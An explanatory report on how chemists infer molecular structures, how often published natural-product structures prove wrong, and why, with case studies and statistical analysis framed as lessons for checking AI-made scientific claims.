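# Wrong molecular structures in the chemical literature and what they teach about checking scientific claims made by AI

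## How chemists infer the structure of a molecule

A molecular structure describes the atoms in a molecule, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Chemists cannot see a molecule through an ordinary microscope, so they infer its structure from how the substance absorbs radiation, scatters X-rays or breaks apart. They have done this for a great many natural products, which are compounds that living organisms make and that chemists usually isolate in small amounts. Some of the published structures later turned out not to match the substance that was measured, an error chemists call a misassignment. The literature documents many misassignments, often including who found the mistake and how. These accounts can help people decide how to check the work of AI systems, which now identify substances and draw other scientific conclusions.

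### Constitution and configuration

Menthol, the cooling compound in mint, has the formula C₁₀H₂₀O. Six of its ten carbon atoms form a ring. One ring carbon carries a hydroxyl group (an oxygen with a hydrogen on it), another a methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens), and a third an isopropyl group (three carbons in a small fork). A molecule's constitution is the full list of which atoms bond to which. The standard glossary entry, *constitution* (2025) from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), also includes whether each bond is single, double or triple, but excludes the atoms' positions in space.

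Configuration is the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Shapes that a molecule can reach just by twisting about its bonds are conformations, which IUPAC (1997) excludes from configuration. Three of menthol's ring carbons are stereocentres, meaning that the four groups around each of them can be arranged in two ways, and twisting cannot turn one into the other. Two options at each of three centres make eight stereoisomers. They form four pairs of mirror images, which *Current Knowledge on the Vascular Effects of Menthol* lists as menthol, neomenthol, isomenthol and neoisomenthol, each in a (+) and a (−) form. A sample's relative configuration is enough to identify which of the four pairs it belongs to. Its absolute configuration also identifies which of the two mirror images it is.

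These differences have physical effects. In *Differential Activation of TRPM8 by the Stereoisomers of Menthol*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) applied several stereoisomers of menthol to cultured cells that carried TRPM8, the protein that menthol acts on to produce a cool sensation. (−)-Menthol, the most abundant form in nature, reached half its full effect at about 63 micromoles per litre. (+)-Neomenthol, which differs only in the direction of the hydroxyl group, needed about 206 micromoles per litre at the same voltage.

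### What each measurement tells and leaves open

A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge and measures the masses of the resulting ions. An accurate mass helps identify the molecular formula, but many combinations of atoms weigh almost the same. Calculations on 1.6 million formulas in *Metabolomic database annotations via query of elemental compositions* showed that even an accuracy of one part per million leaves too many possibilities, especially for molecules heavier than about 300 hydrogen atoms. Most elements occur in nature as a mixture of isotopes, which are lighter and heavier atoms of the same element, so each formula produces a cluster of peaks with characteristic heights. According to the same calculations, an instrument accurate to three parts per million that also measures those heights to within 2% usually rules out more than 95% of the false formulas. It outperforms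 a hypothetical instrument with thirty times finer mass accuracy but no information on the heights.

The spectrometer can also break the ions and measure the masses of the fragments. These masses narrow the choice of structure further, but Koyama (2026) points out in *The Verification Wall in Microbial Metabolomics* that knowing the fragments is different from knowing how the atoms were joined. Isomers, molecules with the same formula but different structures, have exactly the same mass. All eight stereoisomers of menthol have the same mass, as do thousands of other molecules that share menthol's formula but have very different structures.

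Infrared light reveals whether certain groups of atoms are present, but very little about what surrounds them (Elyashberg, Blinov and colleagues, 2009, *Computer-assisted methods for molecular structure elucidation*). Most of the information about an unknown compound comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). In a strong magnetic field, the nuclei of hydrogen and carbon-13 (a heavier natural form of carbon) respond to radio waves at frequencies that vary slightly with each atom's surroundings. An NMR spectrum records these responses as a row of signals. The position of a signal, in parts per million (ppm), is its chemical shift.

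One-dimensional NMR gives that row and little else about how the atoms connect. Two-dimensional NMR shows which nuclei influence each other, and chemists combine several versions of it:

- HSQC pairs each carbon with the hydrogens it carries.
- COSY links hydrogens two or three bonds apart, which usually places them on the same carbon or on neighbouring ones.
- HMBC links a hydrogen to carbons two or three bonds away, without showing which of the two distances applies.
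- NOESY picks up hydrogens that lie close together in space, however many bonds separate them, and so gives clues to relative configuration.

A chemist can piece together a carbon skeleton from enough such links. But Elyashberg and colleagues estimated a chance of about 50% that a molecule's spectra contain at least one link longer than the standard range, and at the time they knew of no experiment that reliably identified the long ones. A chemist who mistakes a long link for a standard one will join two atoms that are not neighbours. The review *Are we still chasing molecules that were never there?* (2024) explains that flexible molecules change shape faster than an NMR experiment can follow, so the spectrum is an average over many conformations. That average need not correspond to any single shape a chemist might draw.

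Ordinary NMR also gives identical spectra for mirror images. Chemists use polarised light to tell them apart. Two mirror-image compounds rotate its plane by equal amounts in opposite directions, which is where the (+) and (−) in menthol's names come from. They also absorb left- and right-handed circularly polarised light differently, which is called circular dichroism. To infer a structure from either measurement, the chemist has to compare it with that of a related compound of known structure or with a calculated curve.

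A recent paper shows how much of a structure these methods can determine together. *Resorcylic Acid Lactones and Isocoumarin Derivatives from the Marine-Associated Polar Fungus* (Yu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ten compounds, four of them new, isolated from a fungus that grows on Antarctic moss. For one of the new compounds, the ion's mass gave the formula C₁₇H₂₄O₇, which implies a total of six rings or double bonds. COSY and HMBC links then gave the constitution, but not the configuration of two stereocentres far apart on flexible chains. The team had too little material to determine these by chemical reactions, so they calculated the expected carbon shifts for all four stereoisomers and found tentative support for one mirror-image pair over the other. Comparing carbon shifts could not distinguish the two members of that pair. Related compounds from the same fungus offered some evidence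 for one of them, but the team called this argument speculative and left the absolute configuration undetermined.

In X-ray diffraction, a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, from which a crystallographer calculates where the electrons are densest and so where the atoms sit. Chhetri, Lavoie and colleagues, in *Recent trends in the structural revision of natural products*, say the method has long been regarded as the gold standard, and list its limits: it needs enough material, the material has to crystallise, it does not always establish the absolute configuration, and crystallographers have sometimes misread the bonding.

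### An inverse problem

Chemists can, in principle, use physics to predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure. To identify an unknown substance, they have to infer the structure from the spectrum, and several structures may fit the same data. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. Chhetri and colleagues describe the chemist's procedure as discarding every solution except the most logical one. According to Elyashberg and colleagues, if *N* isomers share a formula, the chemist must reject *N* − 1 of them.

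*N* grows very fast as molecules get larger. *Development of an open-source software for isomer enumeration* gives 13,372 possible constitutions for menthol's formula. Vitamin B5 has only four more non-hydrogen atoms than menthol, but *Surge* (McKay, Yirik and Steinbeck, 2022) gives 1,652,346,465 for its formula. Both are mathematical counts that include many molecules that would fall apart at once. Elyashberg and colleagues estimate that complex molecules of medium size have 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ isomers, and they found that listing every isomer and eliminating them one by one is practical only up to about 15 non-hydrogen atoms.

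Configuration multiplies the number of possible structures again. A molecule with *n* stereocentres has up to 2ⁿ stereoisomers (symmetry can reduce the number). Five stereocentres, a modest number for a natural product, give 32 stereoisomers, which form 16 mirror-image pairs, or relative configurations. Ordinary NMR can at best identify the right pair, so choosing between its two mirror images requires other evidence. Ten stereocentres give 1,024 stereoisomers in 512 pairs, all with the same constitution.

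Elyashberg and colleagues offer a way to measure progress through such a list. If all *N* isomers are equally likely at the start and *n* of them remain after the measurements, the share of the structural information that the chemist has extracted is

*q* = (1 − log₂ *n* / log₂ *N*) × 100%.

If the spectra ruled out all but two of menthol's 13,372 possible constitutions, *q* would be about 93%. The structure would still be undecided, and a chemist who picked one of the two at random would be wrong half the time.

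In practice, a chemist or a program considers only some of the *N* possible structures, called the candidate set. In the study of the Antarctic fungus, Yu and colleagues settled the absolute configuration of another new compound by comparing its circular dichroism spectrum with calculated curves for two candidates. They had already assigned the other stereocentre from the sign of one band in the spectrum, so only two candidates remained. This is ordinary and sensible practice, but it means that the final comparison could not have exposed a mistake in that earlier assignment.

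Interpreting any signal involves the same dependence. If a molecule contains a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen), a carbon signal should appear at around 150 to 200 ppm. If that region is empty, the molecule very probably has no carbonyl. If there is a signal, a carbonyl is one of several possible explanations, because carbon doubly bonded to nitrogen or sulphur can also produce it. Elyashberg and colleagues therefore treat the step from fragment to signal as an axiom and the step from signal to fragment as a hypothesis. The hypothesis holds only if the list of fragments that could cause the signal is complete, and nobody knows every conceivable fragment.

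Their program, Structure Elucidator, lists the candidate structures. Given the published spectra of hopeanolin, a natural product, it generated 68 structures that fitted the links between atoms, cut them to nine with further filters, and ranked those by how well their predicted carbon spectra matched the measured one. The published structure ranked first. Another compound, cleospinol A, was harder because 15 of its 76 COSY and HMBC links were longer than standard. The program detected contradictions and corrected some of them automatically, but then returned no structures. An empty list alerts the chemist to a problem, but a wrong assumption can also produce a list of plausible structures that omits the right one, so that a wrong structure ranks first. People working without a program run the same risk, and Chhetri and colleagues warn that individual bias can replace testing all the possible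 hypotheses.

### Four levels of identification

Much of today's chemistry deals with known compounds in complicated mixtures such as blood. Metabolomics, the large-scale measurement of small molecules in living things, may find thousands of signals in a single sample, and laboratories identify the compounds behind them using very different kinds of evidence. In *Proposed minimum reporting standards for chemical analysis*, a paper for the Metabolomics Standards Initiative, Sumner, Amberg and colleagues (2007) asked researchers to report one of four levels for each identification. The last column of the table below comes from a study of umbilical cord blood that used this scheme, *Combined cord blood metabolomic and clinical signatures discriminate small for gestational age*.

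| Level | What the laboratory reports | Evidence | Number in the cord-blood study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified compound | At least two independent measurements that match a reference standard under identical conditions | 482 |
| 2 | Putatively annotated compound | Physical and chemical properties or similarity to library spectra, without a reference standard | 1,173 |
| 3 | Putatively characterised class | Properties or spectra typical of a class of compounds | 73 |
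| 4 | Unknown | A distinct, measurable signal without an identity | 30,825 |

A reference standard is an authentic physical sample of the compound, and only level 1 requires one. Values that another laboratory measured on its own sample do not qualify, so Sumner and colleagues assign identifications based on them to level 2. In the cord-blood study, about 1.5% of the entries reached level 1. The lower levels also leave configuration open. *Analysis of blood untargeted metabolomic characteristics of different subtypes of rosacea* notes that its level 2 and level 3 identifications cannot distinguish stereoisomers. Even at level 1, Sumner and colleagues remark, establishing configuration often takes more than two measurements. For instance, the mirror image of the standard would match it equally well in mass and ordinary NMR.

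The level 1 test is meant for compounds that chemists already know. A newly isolated natural product has no authentic sample to compare it with, so Sumner and colleagues ask for a full characterisation instead: purification, accurate mass, fragments, one- and two-dimensional NMR and other spectra. A second sample, of known origin, becomes available only if a chemist later builds the molecule from simple materials (total synthesis). Until then, the published structure usually rests on inference alone.

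### Scientific claims made by AI

Chemists have used computers to help infer structures since the 1960s. According to McKay and colleagues, DENDRAL, a program that proposed structures from mass spectra, grew out of NASA's plans to search for life on Mars. Newer systems are trained on large collections of spectra. Before purifying anything, Yu and colleagues used one of these systems, DeepSAT, to predict from HSQC spectra which classes of compound were present in crude extracts. They used the predictions to decide which extracts to pursue.

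In this report, a scientific claim made by AI is a conclusion about the world that a system draws from data, such as the identity of a substance. Examples are DeepSAT's prediction that an extract contains a certain class of compound and a complete structure that a program reports for an unknown substance. Calculating the spectrum of a structure that a chemist has supplied does not count as a claim, nor does drafting the paper. Koyama stresses that programs which predict spectra rank candidates and do not confirm any of them. A ranked list therefore becomes a claim about a substance only when a person or a system reports the top entry as what the sample contains.

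## How often published structures turn out to be wrong

Chemists count wrong structures in two ways. A revision count is the number of structures corrected so far. In an audit, chemists check every structure in a defined set, including ones that nobody had reason to doubt. Only an audit can estimate the base rate, which is the chance that a published structure is wrong before anyone knows anything else about it. For natural products, recent revision counts come to between 1% and 2% of the compounds. The nearest thing to an audit, a check of nearly 170 alkaloids, estimated that about 21% of the structures were wrong. Both figures can be right, because revision counts include only the errors that have already been corrected.

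### Counting corrections

*ACD/Structure Elucidator*, a history of one structure-solving program, reports that a 2005 review by Nicolaou and Snyder found roughly 1,000 articles published from 1990 to 2004 with structures that needed revision. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of structures published in those years.

*Pitfalls in the structural elucidation of small molecules* (Shen, Appendino and Guo, 2022) gives a more detailed count for marine natural products, from sources such as sponges, corals, algae and microbes. It lists 215 compounds whose structures were revised between July 2010 and August 2021, with the original structure, the revised one and the grounds for the change. Only 88 of the 215 were first reported in 2010 or later. The oldest errors, in the structures of two julichromes, date from 1970 and were not corrected for fifty years. *False Novelty in Antibacterial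 Natural-Product Discovery* (Al-Hamoud, 2026) mistakenly treats all 215 structures as first reported within the eleven years the list covers. It also refers to the field's error rate, which cannot be calculated from a list of revisions alone.

Estimating an error rate requires the number of new compounds reported during the survey period. The annual review *Marine natural products* counted 1,163 for 2013 (Blunt, Copp and colleagues, 2015), 1,490 for 2019 (Carroll, Copp and colleagues, 2021) and 1,407 for 2020 (Carroll, Copp and colleagues, 2022). At the average of those three years, about 1,350, the survey's eleven years and two months would have produced some 15,000 new compounds. Dividing the 215 corrections by 15,000 gives 1.4%, but that includes corrections to older compounds. Using only the 88 from roughly the same period lowers the figure to 0.6%. That is too low, because a structure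 published in 2019 had been in print for barely two years when the survey closed, so few people had had the chance to find errors in it.

The count also depends heavily on who looks for errors. Two papers co-written by Andrei Kutateladze, a chemist at the University of Denver, account for 25 of the 215 entries. The 2017 paper dealt with compounds containing halogens such as bromine and chlorine, and the 2020 paper dealt with a family of coral compounds called briarellins. Without them, the list would be about 12% shorter, though the literature would contain just as many mistakes.

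Later editions of the annual review report 45 revised structures for 2023 (Carroll, Copp and colleagues, 2025) and 48 for 2024 (Carroll, Copp and colleagues, 2026), compared with an average of about 19 a year for the 215 in the survey. Chemists may now revise structures more often, or the annual review may count more generously. The increase does not show whether chemists make more mistakes than they used to. A count of revisions may also miss some doubtful structures because nobody has yet proposed a replacement. For example, chemists who synthesised the published structure of marinoaziridine B, a bacterial compound, obtained NMR spectra that clearly disagreed with those of the natural substance. This puts the published structure in serious doubt, but the synthesis did not by itself identify the correct one.

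The way errors are corrected skews the count further. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' summary of the marine survey, *Researchers Reveal Major Pitfalls Plaguing Structural Elucidation of Marine Natural Products* (2022), attributes 38% of the corrections to total synthesis, 17% to a fresh reading of the NMR data, about 17% to computer-aided methods and 9% to X-ray diffraction. (It attributes 23% of the original mistakes to the analysis of through-space NMR signals, 23% to the comparison of NMR spectra, 10% to chemical derivatisation and 7% to mass spectrometry.) Total synthesis is slow and expensive, and chemists mostly attempt it on molecules that interest them, so a dull compound with a wrong structure may never be synthesised. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also notes that marine organisms are hard to collect again, which makes errors in this field harder to discover.

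The share of published structures that have been corrected can be estimated for compounds from bacteria and fungi, because one database aims to hold every known microbial natural product. *The Natural Products Atlas 3.0* (Poynton, van Santen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database held 36,545 compounds and that its team had just entered 590 corrections, or 1.6%. Until then the database had recorded each structure as its discoverers first published it. To find the corrections, the team trained a classifier to recognise articles about changed structures from their titles and abstracts, and ran it on 268,824 articles from ten chemistry journals. Curators then read 4,418 candidates and found 411 that changed the structure of a microbial compound.

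Some of the 590 correct no error, because they fill in a stereocentre that the discoverers had left open. Another 81 are entries that the curators removed, either because the supposedly new compound was already known or because the structure was wrong and nobody could determine the right one. A revision can also be wrong. In 2002 one group changed the structure of the antibiotic medermycin, and six months later another group published a rebuttal that reinstated the original.

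In other respects, 590 is too low. When Poynton and colleagues tested the classifier, it missed about one in five of the articles it should have caught. It also used only titles and abstracts, and chemists often mention a reassignment only in passing in the body of a paper. The team describes the work as incomplete and accepts that the database may contain wrong structures that nobody has re-examined yet.

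### What 1.6% implies

A wrong structure enters a revision count only if somebody re-examines it and the re-examination exposes the error. In symbols plain enough to need no letters:

corrections found = structures × error rate × share re-examined × chance of detection.

The chance of detection here includes the chance that whoever compiles the count finds the paper with the correction. Suppose a field has published 10,000 structures and 10% of them are wrong. Chemists have re-examined a quarter of all the structures, and each error among those has an 80% chance of ending up in the count. The count will then be 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 200, or 2% of the structures. Taking that 2% as the error rate would understate the true rate by a factor of five.

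The same calculation can be done in reverse. The table below starts from the 590 corrections in the Natural Products Atlas, counts them all as genuine errors, and shows what must be true if the real error rate is 5, 10 or 20%. The last column assumes an illustrative 80% chance of detection.

| If the true error rate is | Wrong structures among 36,545 | Share of them corrected so far | Still uncorrected | Share re-examined, at 80% detection |
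|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,830 | 32% | about 1,240 | 40% |
| 10% | about 3,650 | 16% | about 3,060 | 20% |
| 20% | about 7,310 | 8% | about 6,720 | 10% |

All three rows fit the 590 corrections equally well. Choosing between them would require knowing how many of the 36,545 structures chemists have seriously re-examined, which cannot be worked out from the number of corrections. That number does give a minimum error rate, but no comparable maximum. Even if chemists had re-examined every compound and caught every error, 1.6% of the structures would have needed changing, or somewhat less if the filled-in stereocentres are excluded.

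The formula assumes that chemists re-examine right and wrong structures equally often. But they are more likely to re-examine a structure that looks odd, so wrong structures may get more than their share of attention. Chemists could then have corrected a third of the errors while re-examining much less than a third of the literature. Strictly, the third term should be the share of *wrong* structures that chemists have re-examined, which is even harder to find out than the overall share.

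### A check of nearly 170 alkaloids

Novitskiy and Kutateladze, in Denver, checked nearly 170 published structures of alkaloids, which are natural products that contain nitrogen, such as morphine and quinine. In *DU8ML*, they calculated the carbon NMR spectrum that each structure should give and compared it with the measured one. They proposed new structures for 35, about 21%. They could calculate this rate because they also counted the structures that passed, which a count of revisions leaves out.

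The same group had earlier estimated error rates for classes of natural products with features that chemists find difficult. These included marine compounds containing halogens, compounds with a three- or four-membered ring that includes an oxygen atom, and compounds with three five-membered rings fused together. Novitskiy and Kutateladze write that the share of wrong structures in such classes "could be as high as 12-20%". This is worded as an upper estimate and covers classes where errors were expected, so it can't be applied to natural products in general.

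Chance is the easiest source of error to assess in the figure of 35 failures in 170. If the 170 were a random sample of all published alkaloids, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate (Wilson's method) would run from about 15% to 27%. A true rate outside that range would rarely produce 35 failures in 170.

Even as a measure of chance variation alone, that interval is probably too narrow. It treats the alkaloids as independent, but several of the revised structures come from the same original paper, such as magnificines A and B from a Red Sea sponge, or clonorosins A and B from a soil fungus. A team that misreads one compound can easily misread a related one in the same way. In the extreme case, where the alkaloids came in pairs that were always both right or both wrong, the sample would be equivalent to only 85 independent alkaloids, and the interval would widen to roughly 13 to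 30%.

The bigger worry is how the examples were selected, which the interval doesn't account for. Novitskiy and Kutateladze say they "selected arbitrarily" the examples for their paper, which is different from selecting at random. A random sample would give every published alkaloid a known chance of being picked, but these were picked by people who have spent years looking for mistakes and may well have become good at spotting them. Even a moderate bias could produce the result. If just 5% of all published alkaloids were wrong, but a wrong one were five times as likely as a right one to be picked, wrong structures would make up 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.95), or 21%, of the sample. With a true rate of 10%, they would need to be only about 2.3 times as likely to be picked. Checking more alkaloids chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but not reduce the bias.

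There is no evidence that the bias was that large, or that there was any. Novitskiy and Kutateladze point out that their rate agrees with earlier estimates, but those came from the same laboratory, from related methods and from classes with known difficulties, so the agreement is weak support. The rate may also understate errors in one respect, because the calculations test only relative configuration, and a published structure that is the mirror image of the real substance would pass.

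The 35 structures may not all be wrong, because most of these judgments rest on calculation and chemists had not made the revised molecules to test them. Some of the judgments are still hard to doubt. For a set of alkaloids with correct structures, the calculated carbon shifts typically differed from the measured ones by 0.8 to 1.4 ppm. The difference was 9.5 ppm for the published structure of acanthiline A, a mangrove compound, and 1.4 ppm for the revised structure, which turned out to be that of a compound already known from a related plant. For asiaticumine B, the group could compare measured shifts with measured shifts, and the reported carbon values agreed to within 0.65 ppm with those of lycorine N-oxide, a known alkaloid.

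Other cases were closer. The mismatch for the published structures of securingines C and D was less than 1.7 ppm, which Novitskiy and Kutateladze call marginally acceptable, but they revised both because other structures fitted better. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the structure is wrong. X-ray diffraction had already established the structure of dendrocrepidine F, another alkaloid in the paper, yet its published carbon shifts were off by 3.8 ppm. The spectrum in the original paper contains seven extra peaks, and it is unclear how the values in its table were chosen. Without the crystal structure, dendrocrepidine F could have been mistaken for a misassignment. If eight of the 35 revisions proved unnecessary, the rate would be 16% instead of 21%, a smaller change than a modest selection bias could cause.

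### What counts as an error

So far, "error" has meant any difference between the published structure and the real one, from an incorrect carbon skeleton to a single group pointing the wrong way. Shen and colleagues sorted their 215 marine cases by what the revision changed.

| What the revision changed | Number of structures |
|---|---|
| Which carbons are bonded to each other | 13 |
| The make-up of a ring that includes atoms other than carbon | 42 |
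| The identity of a functional group (a small reactive unit such as a hydroxyl) | 9 |
| The position of a functional group | 19 |
| The arrangement around a double bond | 6 |
| One stereocentre | 55 |
| Several stereocentres | 54 |
| Absolute configuration | 17 |

The first four rows are the 83 errors of constitution (39%). The other 132 structures (61%) had the right atoms bonded to one another but the wrong arrangement in space. Only 13 of the errors are wrong carbon skeletons, but all 215 matter to someone planning to synthesise one of these compounds.

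The alkaloid rate also falls, from 21% to 11% or less, if only errors of constitution are counted. Novitskiy and Kutateladze call mistakes at individual stereocentres the most common kind, and at least 17 of their 35 revisions concern configuration alone. Neither figure is more correct than the other, because the importance of a wrong stereocentre depends on how the structure is used. It makes no difference to a chemist using a mass spectrum to recognise a compound, but it may make a large one to a pharmacologist, as it does between menthol and neomenthol.

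Smaller collections show a similar split. Al-Hamoud describes eight antibacterial compounds whose structures chemists corrected or completed between 2020 and 2025, and in six of them the problem was only in the configuration. The same was true of 13 of the 21 revised structures in an older set that the review cites. These proportions cover only the errors that chemists have found, and undiscovered errors could be distributed differently. For example, absolute configuration accounts for only 17 of the marine cases, perhaps because chemists seldom get it wrong, or perhaps because such errors are hard to notice with ordinary NMR.

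The total also depends on whether one counts structures or entries. *Structure Revision of Pyranoxanthones via DFT-Assisted 13C NMR Analysis and NAPROC-13 Platform* (Sánchez-Martínez, Morán-Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) revised 47 pyranoxanthones, compounds in which at least one extra oxygen-containing ring is attached to a three-ring core. The paper groups 17 of them, all synthetic derivatives, under a single entry, so the count is either 47 wrong structures or 31 wrong entries. The marine list similarly gives four briarellins a single number.

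### The missing random sample

The pyranoxanthone study comes closer than most to a systematic search. Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues worked out the typical carbon shifts for each variant of the ring system from 76 compounds, favouring those with crystal structures, total syntheses or good spectra. They then searched a database of published carbon spectra, variant by variant, for compounds that did not fit. Besides the 47 compounds they revised, they found five more whose published structures fail but for which they could offer no replacement. The database covers more than 28,000 natural products, including about 1,700 xanthones, the larger family to which pyranoxanthones belong. Calculating an error rate would still require the number of pyranoxanthones the search covered. Dividing 47 by 1,700 would not give one, because the 1,700 include other xanthones and the 47 include 17 synthetic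 derivatives, which are not natural products.

Other recent collections are not presented as representative. Beduru and Kutateladze (2026), in *Brief overview of recently reported misassigned natural products*, review errors that the Denver group corrected between 2018 and 2025, which they call "a personal selection". Al-Hamoud also chose cases deliberately, for their relevance, variety and recency. Such cases show that modern instruments have not ended misassignment. They do not show that poor instruments were not the main cause, which Al-Hamoud infers from the fact that the Denver collection is not much smaller than the older set of 21. The size of a collection depends on how hard somebody looked. The error rate could have halved while better software let the same group find twice the share of the remaining mistakes.

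A search found no audit of randomly chosen natural products, though the search was not exhaustive. Sampling would be easy, because the Natural Products Atlas already provides a list to draw from. If each structure could be checked reliably, about 400 chosen at random would be enough to estimate a true error rate of 10% to within three percentage points. Reliable checks would be expensive, because many of the 400 would have no surviving sample and no synthesis to compare with.

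Until somebody does this, the overall error rate for natural products remains unmeasured. Corrections so far imply that it is at least about 1%. For alkaloids, the Denver result makes a rate of 10 or 20% plausible but doesn't rule out 5%.

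## Why careful chemists published wrong structures

Most of these mistakes came from capable people. Williams, Elyashberg and Blinov (2013) analysed a number of them in *Structural revisions of natural products by Computer Assisted Structure Elucidation (CASE) Systems* and attribute them to "highly qualified and skilled chemists". Chhetri and colleagues examined what had gone wrong in the original work behind 23 revisions from 2012 to 2017, and conclude that every wrong structure comes from a failure to recognise other possibilities. That describes many of their cases, but it doesn't identify the step at which the chemist went wrong. A chemist can miss the right structure while working out the formula, drawing up candidates, searching the literature or assigning the configuration, and some missed it at more than one of these steps.

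### The right structure was never a candidate

In *Macahydantoins A and B, two new thiohydantoin derivatives from Maca (Lepidium meyenii)*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2017) described two similar compounds from the roots of maca, a Peruvian vegetable. They assigned both the same core, a pair of six-membered rings that share three atoms. They then confirmed the structure of macahydantoin A by synthesising it. Elyashberg, Tyagarajan and colleagues (2023) write in *Enhancing Efficiency of Natural Product Structure Revision* that Yu's team took this as support for the structure of macahydantoin B too. The analogy was reasonable, but the synthesis had tested only A's structure.

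Less than five months later, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2017) reported a third relative, macahydantoin C, in *Biomimetic Synthesis of Macahydantoins A and B from Lepidium meyenii*. It differed from the published structure of B only in lacking a methoxy group (a methyl group attached through an oxygen), yet much of its NMR spectrum looked quite different. Zhou and colleagues synthesised the published structure of B and found that its spectra did not match those of the natural compound. They then synthesised an alternative with two five-membered rings, which did match. Two features of the HMBC data had counted against the published structure. One link would have had to span four bonds instead of the usual two or three, and another link that should have appeared was missing. Either can happen with a correct structure, so both were easy to excuse.

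Elyashberg and colleagues later gave the original team's carbon shifts and links to the program Structure Elucidator. It produced 124 structures in six seconds and ranked the right one first.

A program can also leave out the right structure. Dichomitol is a fungal compound whose structure chemists published in 2004 and revised in 2011. When Elyashberg and colleagues ran the program on the original data and allowed no long links, it returned only the wrong structure published in 2004, which could have seemed to rule out any other. When they allowed one long link, it returned 28 structures and still ranked the wrong one first. The right structure appeared only when they allowed two, and it ranked first among 269.

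Analogy can also spread an error through a family of compounds. The chondropsins, from sponges, contain two carbonyl groups, either of which could form a certain ester bond. To find out which one did, chemists attached a methyl group to the free acid of chondropsin A and saw that the methyl lay close to a particular hydrogen. Others applied the answer to related compounds, including poecillastrin C. But two hydrogens lie close enough to that methyl group to give a signal, so the observation did not settle the question. Chhetri and colleagues report that chemists finally tested poecillastrin C with a reaction that attacks esters more readily than acids, and the result suggested that the other carbonyl forms the bond.

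As with marinoaziridine B, a synthesis can refute a structure without revealing the right one. *Total Synthesis of the Nominal Structure of (+)-Talaromyolide D* reports a synthesis of the published structure, whose spectra did not match those of the natural compound. The chemists suspected that one or more stereocentres were wrong, and calculated spectra for 33 structures that varied the centres in the doubtful region. Each had at least five discrepancies with the natural compound's spectra.

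### A wrong formula at the start

A chemist considers only structures that fit the molecular formula, so a wrong formula rules out the right structure, however good the NMR spectra are.

*Magnificines A and B, Antimicrobial Marine Alkaloids* (Youssef, Asfour and colleagues, 2021) describes two compounds isolated from a Red Sea sponge, in amounts of 1.6 and 1.2 milligrams. An ion of mass 282.0961 matched C₁₁H₁₇NO₆ plus sodium to within three parts per million, and the carbon spectrum showed the expected 11 signals. The team used the NMR links to assemble a seven-membered ring and a five-membered one. Two oxygens and a hydrogen in the formula were still unplaced, so the team attached them to one of the carbons, which gave a ring system that nobody had reported before.

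Novitskiy and Kutateladze could not reconcile this structure with the measured spectra. After calculating a series of alternatives, they revised magnificine A and B to loliolide, a very common natural product with the formula C₁₁H₁₆O₃, and its epimer (a stereoisomer that differs at one centre). The published NMR data for those two compounds matched the measured spectra. The proposed and revised formulas differ by nitric acid, HNO₃. In the mass spectrum of one of the sponge compounds, by far the tallest peak was at 219.08, close to the 219.099 expected for loliolide plus sodium. Youssef and colleagues had explained this peak as a fragment of their larger molecule.

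The source of the nitric acid is unclear. If it had simply stuck to loliolide in the spectrometer, the combined ion would have had exactly the same mass as the one Youssef and colleagues calculated, and a more accurate instrument would not have helped. Counting carbons would not have helped either, since both formulas have 11. As a last check, the team calculated a circular dichroism curve for the wrong constitution, and it agreed well with the measured one. The calculation could help them choose between stereoisomers of that structure, but it gave no sign that the structure itself was wrong.

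Other teams got the formula wrong in simpler ways. The discoverers of coagulin, a steroid from a medicinal plant, mistook an ion that had lost a molecule of water for the intact molecule. The missing H₂O made the formula imply one ring or double bond too many, which they explained with an oxygen bridge that the molecule does not have. The published structures of the aldingenins, compounds from a red alga, had one bromine atom, but the compounds contain two bromines and a chlorine. That combination has a distinctive isotope pattern. Chhetri and colleagues are unsure how anyone missed it, but suggest that the signals of the intact molecules may have been too weak.

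### A known compound mistaken for a new one

Like loliolide, kojic acid was a familiar compound that received a new name and structure. Novitskiy and Kutateladze discuss the case in a 2022 overview. The compound's supposed discoverers called it plantarone and presented it as new, with antioxidant and anticancer properties. Hill and Sutherland, two reviewers of recent literature, called its structure "impossibly strained", and the Denver calculations pointed to kojic acid. The calculations were hardly necessary, because the published carbon shifts of plantarone and kojic acid typically differed by only 0.67 ppm, even though the two teams had used different solvents.

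Elyashberg and colleagues recount how another group discovered that the structure published for pyrostatin B was wrong. The group had isolated a compound from a sponge and worked out the same structure for it, but its spectra differed from those of pyrostatin B. They synthesised the compound and showed that the structure belonged to their own substance. They then searched the literature and found that the spectra of pyrostatin B matched those of ectoine, a known compound. Pyrostatin A turned out to be 5-hydroxyectoine. There had been a clue in the carbon spectrum of pyrostatin B, where the methyl signal lay at 18.9 ppm. Structure Elucidator's rules forbid that value for a methyl group attached to an atom other than carbon, as it was in the published structure. The program never generated that structure, and it ranked ectoine first of 16 candidates.

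Searching a database by carbon shifts can expose a misassigned structure when the substance is already known. Plantarone, pyrostatin B and the magnificines were known substances, and their measured shifts had matches. A search by structure or formula would have missed these matches because the chemists had got those wrong, but a search by carbon shifts could have found them. Al-Hamoud treats rediscovery and misassignment as two failures with different remedies, and argues that comparison with databases cannot detect a misassigned structure because it has no match there, but this holds only when the substance is new.

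Chemists can go on searching for a compound's structure after it has been correctly identified. In 2000 a group published a structure for samoquasine A, from the seeds of the sugar apple. Two years later it withdrew the structure and said, without giving reasons, that the compound was perlolidine, a known alkaloid. Another group proposed a different structure in 2003, and a third synthesised that structure in 2007 and found that it did not match. In 2008 a fourth group compared calculated carbon shifts for 48 isomers and again identified the compound as perlolidine. A synthesis confirmed this in 2018.

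### Data that left the configuration open

*Misassigned natural products and their revised structures* (Yoo, Nam and colleagues, 2016) collects the 21 older revisions that Al-Hamoud cites, 13 of which concern configuration alone. Al-Hamoud counts six such revisions among the eight recent antibacterial compounds, but the correct number is five. The discoverers of bacilotetrin A had swapped two amino acids, which is an error of constitution. The relacidines are among the remaining five, but their discoverers had left the configuration unassigned rather than getting it wrong. In the other four cases, including evybactin, chemists published a wrong configuration and got everything else right.

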